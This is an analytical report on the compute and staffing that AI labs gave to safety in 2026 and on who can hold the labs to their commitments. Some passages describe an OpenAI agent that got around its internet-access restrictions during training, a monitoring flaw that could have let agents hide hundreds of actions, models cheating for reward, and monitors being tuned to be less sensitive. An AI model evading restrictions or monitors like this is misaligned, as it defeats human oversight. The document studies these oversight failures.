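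Anthropic has also published a rare estimate of how much compute its safety work used before the transfers. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12%.

Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the quarter that includes that week. If two-thirds of it went to training, research and internal use, as Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of the year, safety work cost roughly $30 million that week. This figure covers only one week, so one large batch of tests could change it considerably.

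If Anthropic repeated the July estimate for a week in early 2027, using the same method, the result would show whether safety's share of compute had grown along with its staff. Mathur gives numbers for the staff who moved but not for the chips they will use. If the number of safety staff doubles while their share of compute stays at 6%, each person's share will be, on average, half what it was in July.

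### How soon a transferred engineer is useful

Much of the work Anthropic describes suits the people it moved. To make its models better aligned, the company is improving its pretraining data and the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Engineers who built those tasks know where a model can earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted groups of chips to make its most sensitive models harder for hackers to steal. Inference engineers already know how to run a model on thousands of chips.

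Security also requires a lot of ordinary engineering. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei called representative of what companies across the industry are finding with AI-assisted searches. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. A competent product engineer can start fixing known faults within days.

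Alignment research takes longer to learn. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, a researcher has to design an experiment that rules out other explanations, and newcomers often get this wrong. The few researchers who could teach them are already doing urgent work.

Suppose 100 engineers join 120 experienced safety staff. At first, each newcomer does half as much work as an experienced colleague and takes up a fifth of one colleague's time. Together the newcomers do the work of 50 experienced people but take up the time of 20, so the team gains the equivalent of 30 experienced people rather than 100. The gain rises towards 100 as the newcomers learn, but only if they stay.

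The length of the transfers matters. If an engineer needs four weeks to learn a new job, a six-week loan yields two weeks of useful work, and a hundred loans yield 200 weeks. A hundred permanent moves would yield 4,800 weeks in the first year, ignoring holidays, or 24 times as much.

Mathur's report doesn't establish whether the moves are permanent. It would help to know which team each engineer's post now belongs to. When an engineer moves for good, the safety team's headcount rises and the old team has to find a replacement or do less. An engineer on loan still belongs to the old team and probably depends on its manager for the next promotion. That engineer has good reason to choose a task that will be finished before the loan ends.

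The timing is a reason for caution. A lab can easily spare some of its pretraining engineers while pretraining is delayed, but it will want them back in January, when the run is due to start. The moves of senior leaders are harder to interpret. They leave gaps to fill, which suggests that Anthropic is serious, but these leaders are also the people their old teams will miss most.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day rule

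Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did so "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety," and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

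According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in the essay's notes that Anthropic has not halted smaller internal research during the six-week pause, and that this will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. If capability researchers use the time to find a better way to train the model, the January run will benefit from it despite starting later.

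Delaying a training run frees the chips reserved for it, but Anthropic could use them for paying customers or the smaller research that is continuing, rather than for safety experiments. A delay more reliably provides time than computing power, because staff can finish securing the new clusters before the model exists.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a bigger step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Neither ABC News nor Mathur mentions such a pause, and Scripps News also says that Anthropic has kept releasing new models in recent months. The delay to pretraining is much better established because all three report it.

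Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop more capable successors.

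The rule gives safety staff sole use of the lab's best model as a research tool, which is unusual. The size of the benefit depends on when the 14 days begin. If the period starts when training ends and the clearance takes ten days, safety staff get a head start of only four days.

The rule delays capability research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, which would delay research by 10 to 15 days if the new model made researchers 20% faster. He said Anthropic could lengthen its own period over time.

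Much also depends on how Anthropic classifies research, since a manager in a hurry could describe a lot of product research as alignment. Records of which teams used the model would show the obvious breaches, but someone would still have to read the project descriptions to find product research labeled as alignment.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI slowed down earlier than Anthropic. On August 18, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while making its research environments more secure and extending its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on August 28.

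Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. According to The Deep View, Altman told Heath that OpenAI had moved significant compute and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring systems. As well as the Hugging Face attack, Altman cited the behaviour of OpenAI's strongest models, which he said were advancing faster than expected and showing "various degrees of misalignment".

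In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. In early October, after OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* described the company as less active than before. The quiet period ended in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

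A pause in training may be the best time for a safety team that is short of chips to ask for more. Chips reserved for the stopped run would otherwise sit idle or go to whichever team was ready to use them, so the lab gives up little by lending them to safety researchers. It gives up much more once the run restarts, so a team that started a three-month experiment during the August pause would have needed someone to protect its allocation from September onwards.

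### What the 5–10% could mean

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that 5–10% of compute had moved from training to safety.

This could mean 5–10% of all OpenAI's compute or 5–10% of what it had been using for training. If a lab has 100 units and uses 60 for training, 5–10% of the total is 5 to 10 units, while 5–10% of the training compute is 3 to 6. The amount of compute the safety team already had matters even more. Adding 5 units to 1 makes the team's compute six times as large, while adding 5 to 20 raises it by a quarter.

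Either reading would be a large increase over the 1–2% of OpenAI's compute that Superalignment received, according to the New Yorker. But Superalignment wanted compute for research, and much of the compute Chen described may go to monitoring.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, Constantin reports. This figure is different from the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026) explains that OpenAI isn't devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. If running a model for a task takes 100 chip-hours, monitoring it takes roughly another 20, though the exact amount varies a lot with the task.

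The monitoring works in stages to limit the computing power it uses. Detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or part of a word. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to an AI agent that specialises in such checks, and difficult cases go to more powerful agents. These agents presumably use most of the computing power, so the total depends on how often the detectors raise an alarm.

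Monitoring could account for all of Chen's figure. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, an extra 20% for monitoring would equal 5% of the total, or 10% if the work used half. If monitoring does account for the whole figure, OpenAI would be running its models more safely, but its safety researchers might have no more chips for their own experiments than they had in the spring.

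The computing power used for monitoring is the part of these moves most likely to last. OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, and for tests in which models use tools, whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors all use of Astra. OpenAI says that by November it was monitoring frontier models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools. The computing power needed to follow such rules grows as the lab trains and runs more models, unlike the fixed amount OpenAI promised in 2023.

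A weakness of this kind of rule is that every research team that gives up the 20% has a reason to want it lower. Engineers could lower it by building detectors that raise fewer false alarms without missing more bad behaviour, or by simply making the detectors less sensitive, so that they miss more. Both changes would use less compute, so to tell them apart OpenAI would have to plant known misbehaviour in the monitored work and count how much the system catches.

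Research compute has less protection. If OpenAI still reassesses its compute budget every quarter, as it did when the Superalignment team existed, executives could use the next meeting to take back any of the 5–10% that went to research. The safety process OpenAI described in November applies to models rather than budgets, and requires a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use and from there to customers. The Safety Advisory Group may review OpenAI's judgments, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, provides oversight. A strict review could indirectly protect safety research, because a lab that expects to fail it has a reason to fund the work needed to pass.

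### Can outsiders check the moves?

Amodei published his essay on the last day of November, the month pretraining was originally due to start. Outsiders hadn't seen that schedule, so they can't measure the delay against it. A lab whose run was already late because of missing chips or unfinished data could announce the same six-week delay and call it a safety measure. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and its staff transfers make it less likely, but the announcement alone doesn't rule it out.

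Outsiders may not be able to tell when the delay ends, because pretraining takes place inside data centres and a lab can begin it without telling anyone. Anthropic's condition for starting is that it is satisfied with its progress on safety, which it judges itself. Outsiders can't judge that progress well from the number of security issues Anthropic has fixed, because they would also need to know how many serious ones remain. A better condition would be one that two people could check and agree on, such as no known way for an intruder to reach the model's files.

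The blogger thezvi makes a related complaint about Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could no longer build AI safely. In thezvi's reading, Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. A lab that judges the safety of its own work can remain satisfied with it for a long time.

Embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, at the company's invitation. ABC News reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator with similar access could look up the original training schedule, count the engineers who had actually changed jobs, and check again in March. According to thezvi, though, the labs are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly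 to protect trade secrets.

### Whether six weeks is long enough

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial". He argues that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up about half the lead. METR's estimate strengthens his case, because at twice last year's pace, labs make as much progress in six weeks as they did in 12 weeks then. He also writes that Anthropic's safety measures have led to "costly delays" in launching models, both internally and to customers, according to Scripps News.

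A six-week delay gives Anthropic enough time to move a training run to a more secure cluster or fix a known fault in the training tasks. But it is very little time to learn how to supervise a system that can deceive its evaluators, a problem that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a four-year deadline to solve.

The high cost also makes the delay harder to sustain. If a rival releases a much better model in January, Anthropic will have a strong reason to feel satisfied with its progress. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established." In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow development together with other labs, but that some of those labs might not agree, according to The Business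 Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Amodei answers that a lab can get its rivals to follow by going first. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies then, he says, become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Both labs eventually held back training, but OpenAI did so first, in August, when Anthropic still saw no need. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement that, according to UA.News, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

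David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants AI labs to build in the kind of redundancy that nuclear plants and airports have. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

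The August moves fit his description, since both labs made them within weeks of disclosing a break-in. Anthropic's November delay fits it less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. Robinson is asking labs to fund safety even in years when nothing goes wrong, as a nuclear plant does with its backup systems. That is more demanding than making a large transfer after an incident, because in quiet years a lab's product teams would have their best case for getting the engineers back.

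Public attention and the labs' own employees offer some protection against a reversal. An engineer who moved to a safety project in November would know if it closed in February, and might say so. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. He writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to make such safeguards mandatory.

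## Who inside a lab can hold it to its safety commitments

Until Congress passes the kind of law Amodei wants, a safety team that loses chips or staff has to look for help inside its own company or from outsiders the company has let in. It can turn to compliance officers, board committees, employees willing to complain, and outside evaluators. To be of much use, they need to see budgets and staffing, have the power to order changes, and be protected from the executives whose decisions they question.

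To compare those who might hold a lab to its commitments, suppose it allocates 1,000 chips to a safety team for the next quarter, but only 500 arrive. The team's manager complains to the executive who divides the chips, and the executive answers that everyone is short. Someone else then has to learn of the shortfall and be able to correct it.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A lab's safety framework would be the natural place for a promise about resources. Anthropic published the first such framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

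Anthropic's 2026 framework and the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind all require tests and safeguards, but none promises a specific number of chips, staff positions or days of testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, comes closest by giving a Responsible Scaling Officer the duty of overseeing the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources." It doesn't define "sufficient", so a manager and an executive could disagree about whether 500 chips are enough.

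Anthropic once set itself a three-month limit for completing evaluations. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a 2024 round three days late and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer limit may well have been sensible, but anyone could identify the missed deadline only because the policy set a specific number.

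The February policy relies more on public goals. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to create pressure for work that is otherwise hard to "prioritize and resource". One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of January 1, 2027, and a completion date of October 6, 2026.

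A goal with a deadline gives a team some indirect protection. If executives halve the team's supply of chips, the work will probably run late, and Anthropic will have to explain the delay in public. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them, and says they are "not hard commitments". Another early goal was to launch several ambitious security projects, which a lab could do with very few people. Anthropic met that goal by April and replaced it with more detailed ones.

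### What Anthropic removed from its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise gave executives a selfish reason to fund safety teams.

Suppose a safeguard needs $50 million of compute to be ready on time. Without it, the lab has to delay its next model by two months, which would cost $200 million a month. Even an executive with no interest in safety would spend $50 million to avoid losing $400 million. But if the executive thinks there is only a 10% chance that the lab will really have to wait, the expected loss falls to $40 million, and it becomes cheaper not to fund the safeguard.

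The February 2026 policy makes waiting less likely because it commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It must then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

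This leaves out the case of a careless rival close behind, when the pressure to cut safety budgets is probably greatest. Anthropic has a serious argument for leaving it out. If a careful lab stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but that it wanted to prepare for it.

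The earlier pledge was also less strict than it sounds. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered the case where a model already needed stronger safeguards than the company could immediately provide. Anthropic would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the full safeguards were ready. An executive who expected to use that provision would already have seen missing a deadline as less serious.

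Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and the delay it announced in November shows that it sometimes will. But this freedom doesn't help a manager who needs 500 more chips, because an executive who refuses to provide them doesn't risk triggering an automatic delay.

### Officers and committees

On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the best person for that manager to approach. The officer oversees resources, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and shares with the chief executive the final say on whether Anthropic's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. But the policy doesn't give the officer the power to distribute the budget or to overrule the executive who does.

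It also makes the officer responsible for interpreting the policy. The same person therefore has to secure sufficient resources and decide what counts as sufficient. The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and includes no protection against dismissal.

Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches partly compensates for this. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one person who can receive the report is an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, a board member must also be able to receive it. The manager would therefore do better to report the officer for failing to secure enough chips than to report the executive who withheld them.

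Even then, the board might hear too late. Under the policy, Anthropic promises the board quarterly updates on reports of breaches, and a prompt warning only if the company has confirmed the breach and found a material safety risk. If the chips fail to arrive in January and the manager reports it in February, the directors might first read about it at the end of March, when the quarter is over.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer looks at procedures rather than results, and could check that the company had appointed an officer and investigated complaints, but would have no reason to work out how many chips the safety team needed. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but these too are about models.

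OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which executives may reject. If the team with half its chips ran evaluations, the group might notice that the tests weren't thorough, but it would have to take the problem to the same executives who had allocated the chips.

The Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position because its members are directors. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. If the committee credibly threatened a delay, the team would probably get the missing 500 chips within days. But the threat works only if a release depends on the team's research, so such a committee could have done little for Superalignment.

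Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its framework lists the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that may approve a response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Like OpenAI's advisory group, these councils consist of the company's own senior people, and the framework does not mention any role for them in budgets.

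### Employees who complain

Members of the safety team would know about the missing chips before any committee did. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. The ban on criticism had no time limit, and signers couldn't even disclose that the agreement existed.

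A researcher with $2 million in vested equity would have had to weigh that sum against the benefit of telling a reporter about 500 chips, and most people would keep quiet. The agreements were in force for nearly all of Superalignment's existence, which helps explain why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous.

OpenAI removed the clauses that let it take back equity and required employees to stay silent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman wrote that he wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. He also reaffirmed the 20% pledge, this time describing it as at least a fifth of OpenAI's compute for safety measures. Anthropic's policy bars any non-disparagement clause that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

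California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also gives some employees of large AI developers legal protection. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

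The protection has gaps that matter for budgets. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed the missing chips probably wouldn't be protected. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press. A shortage of chips breaks the law only if it leads the lab to violate a legal duty, such as following the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. If the framework doesn't promise 1,000 chips, a team that receives 500 has to argue that the shortage is itself a danger.

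According to its scaling policy, Anthropic meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this compliance framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. In a reply, Amodei listed Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the decisions it had made to its own disadvantage. An employee who reports a breach of the scaling policy therefore can't assume that it also breaks the law.

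Legal protection also does little for an employee whose employer gives another reason for firing them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. thezvi reports that OpenAI's stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Justified or not, the firings would probably make colleagues more hesitant to discuss doubts about a budget with outsiders.

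Employees have had more success when they acted together or were hard to replace. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) describes an October Axios report that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives over safety and regulation. Competition to hire such researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and some researchers had won considerable freedom to speak in public. Axios cited Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for further political spending as an example of their influence.

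These campaigns, like the employees' letter in July, concern regulation and the pace of AI development. A campaign about a single team's chip allocation would be much harder to organise, because few employees know about the allocation and the company could restore it or cut it again at the next quarterly meeting. The researchers with the most leverage are also likely to be those who make models more capable, since rivals pay most for them, so a safety team may need support from the teams it competes with.

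### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. Such an evaluator could in principle look up how many chips the safety team had been allocated, ask the team how many it had received, and publish the difference.

METR placed six researchers at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but argued that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If he is right, METR has to choose a few subjects and skip the rest, and it could easily skip a quarterly chip budget.

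METR first chose to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its published report, which put progress at roughly twice the earlier pace, is the most important result so far from this kind of access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow this progress. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

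The report may still have had consequences. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of that policy by November 19. It isn't clear that METR's work prompted this. But if an outsider can show that a lab has crossed a threshold in its own policy, the lab finds it harder to put off the safeguards tied to it, and the teams that build those safeguards have a better case for getting chips.

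Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. If Accenture published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic, it could lose its other business with the lab as well as the evaluation contract.

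Each of the two companies also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Public figures for safety spending are rare, but this one is low for Anthropic. The company's July estimate of safety's share of compute implies spending of roughly $30 million a week, which would reach $1 billion in about eight months. Unless the $1 billion is on top of existing work, Anthropic could keep the promise while cutting its safety compute by more than four-fifths.

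### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's first test of embedded evaluation ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

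The two evaluators wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Still, in three weeks they found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed or not yet fixed, which is good evidence that outsiders can improve a safety system when they get deep access.

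Short visits have clear limits, however. METR and Redwood researchers also investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often turned out to be wrong or overconfident. (Mother Jones is a critical source here, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

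The four embedded evaluators that OpenAI chose in November are each studying something different. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

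None of these assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. An assessor might learn by accident that a team is missing chips, but the rules make that less likely. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A manager who approached Apollo about a budget therefore could not stay anonymous. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees would probably complain.

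The rules on publication are somewhat better. Apollo plans two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

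One of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access in September, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This approach is reasonable for a pilot but falls short of Altman's promise.

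### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

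The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

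The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a lab plans to have its safety team review 1,000 suspicious conversations a day. If the lab then halves the team's resources and lowers the target to 500, the control is still operating as intended as long as the team reviews 500.

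The board committee has a more useful mandate, because it receives reports directly from the teams that run the controls and must make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. A team that runs monitoring could tell directors that it had received half its chips, without going through the executive who withheld them. A team doing long-term research doesn't operate a control, so it might not have the same right. If the directors do nothing, the Accord gives nobody else a way to make them act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

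A court can force a company to produce its records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state's lawyers could ask for quarterly chip allocations as evidence about that culture. But those records would cover quarters long past, and a judgment years later would not help a research project that stopped in 2026 for lack of compute.

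Amodei's November proposal would make outside testing mandatory and let regulators block the training, internal use or sale of a model when the risk is unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Like the OpenAI board committee's power to delay a release, the proposal would help the teams whose work a model needs in order to pass.

The table applies the three tests to each mechanism as it stood in late 2026. Several answers are inferences from published rules, because the labs disclose little about how these bodies work in practice.

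| Mechanism | Can it see budgets and staffing? | Can it order a change? | Is it safe from the people it checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably, since the officer oversees resources | Can withhold approval of a model; no stated power over budgets | No, the officer is a member of staff |
| Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches | Only what employees report | No, but a report can reach the board | Partly: the policy allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation |
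| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No stated role in budgets | No, it advises executives | No, its members are staff |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors can ask | Can delay a release | Mostly, since its members are directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | No stated role in budgets | Can approve or reject a response to a dangerous ability | No, their members are senior staff |
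| Individual employees | Usually only their own team's | No | Partly: SB 53 protects some staff and some reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the agreed scope includes them | No, but they can publish some findings | Partly: the lab controls access and sometimes pays |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The Accord doesn't require it | No | Partly: independent, but the company chooses it |
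| Board committee under the White House Accord | Can receive reports from safety teams | Yes, on paper | Mostly, though no one can enforce the Accord |

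## How investors, parent companies and a stock listing affect safety budgets

Every leading lab depends on outside money to buy the compute that its executives divide. In late 2026, OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, raised its money privately, Google DeepMind got its money and chips from Google, and Anthropic had just moved from private investors to the stock market. For a safety team, the important differences are who controls the money, what the next payment depends on, and what the lab must disclose about its spending.

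### The board crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019 to pay for compute. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors, even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, accepted a cap on their returns and had no vote on who joined the board. In principle, the board could have ordered executives to honour the 20% compute promise whatever it cost in revenue.

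On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

OpenAI employees had been about to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put that sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and also supplied the chips OpenAI ran on. If the directors had held out, they might have ended up controlling a company with hardly any staff.

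Employees' shares don't fully explain their support for Altman. The board said very little about its reasons for firing him, and many employees trusted him more than they trusted directors they barely knew. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events, found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the board's decision wasn't about safety, so the crisis doesn't show that investors will overrule a board on safety.

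The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed that a board's legal powers may be weak in practice. If a chief executive breaks a promise to a safety team, the directors' strongest sanction is dismissal. After the crisis, OpenAI's directors had good reason to doubt that they could dismiss a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors. Most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's problems with compute also got worse after the crisis.

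### OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. An investor without a vote can therefore change how a lab is governed by making funding depend on the change.

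The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives OpenAI's valuation that month as $500 billion. At that valuation, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

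OpenAI accepted conditions so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, would not challenge its restructuring. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can still stop a release.

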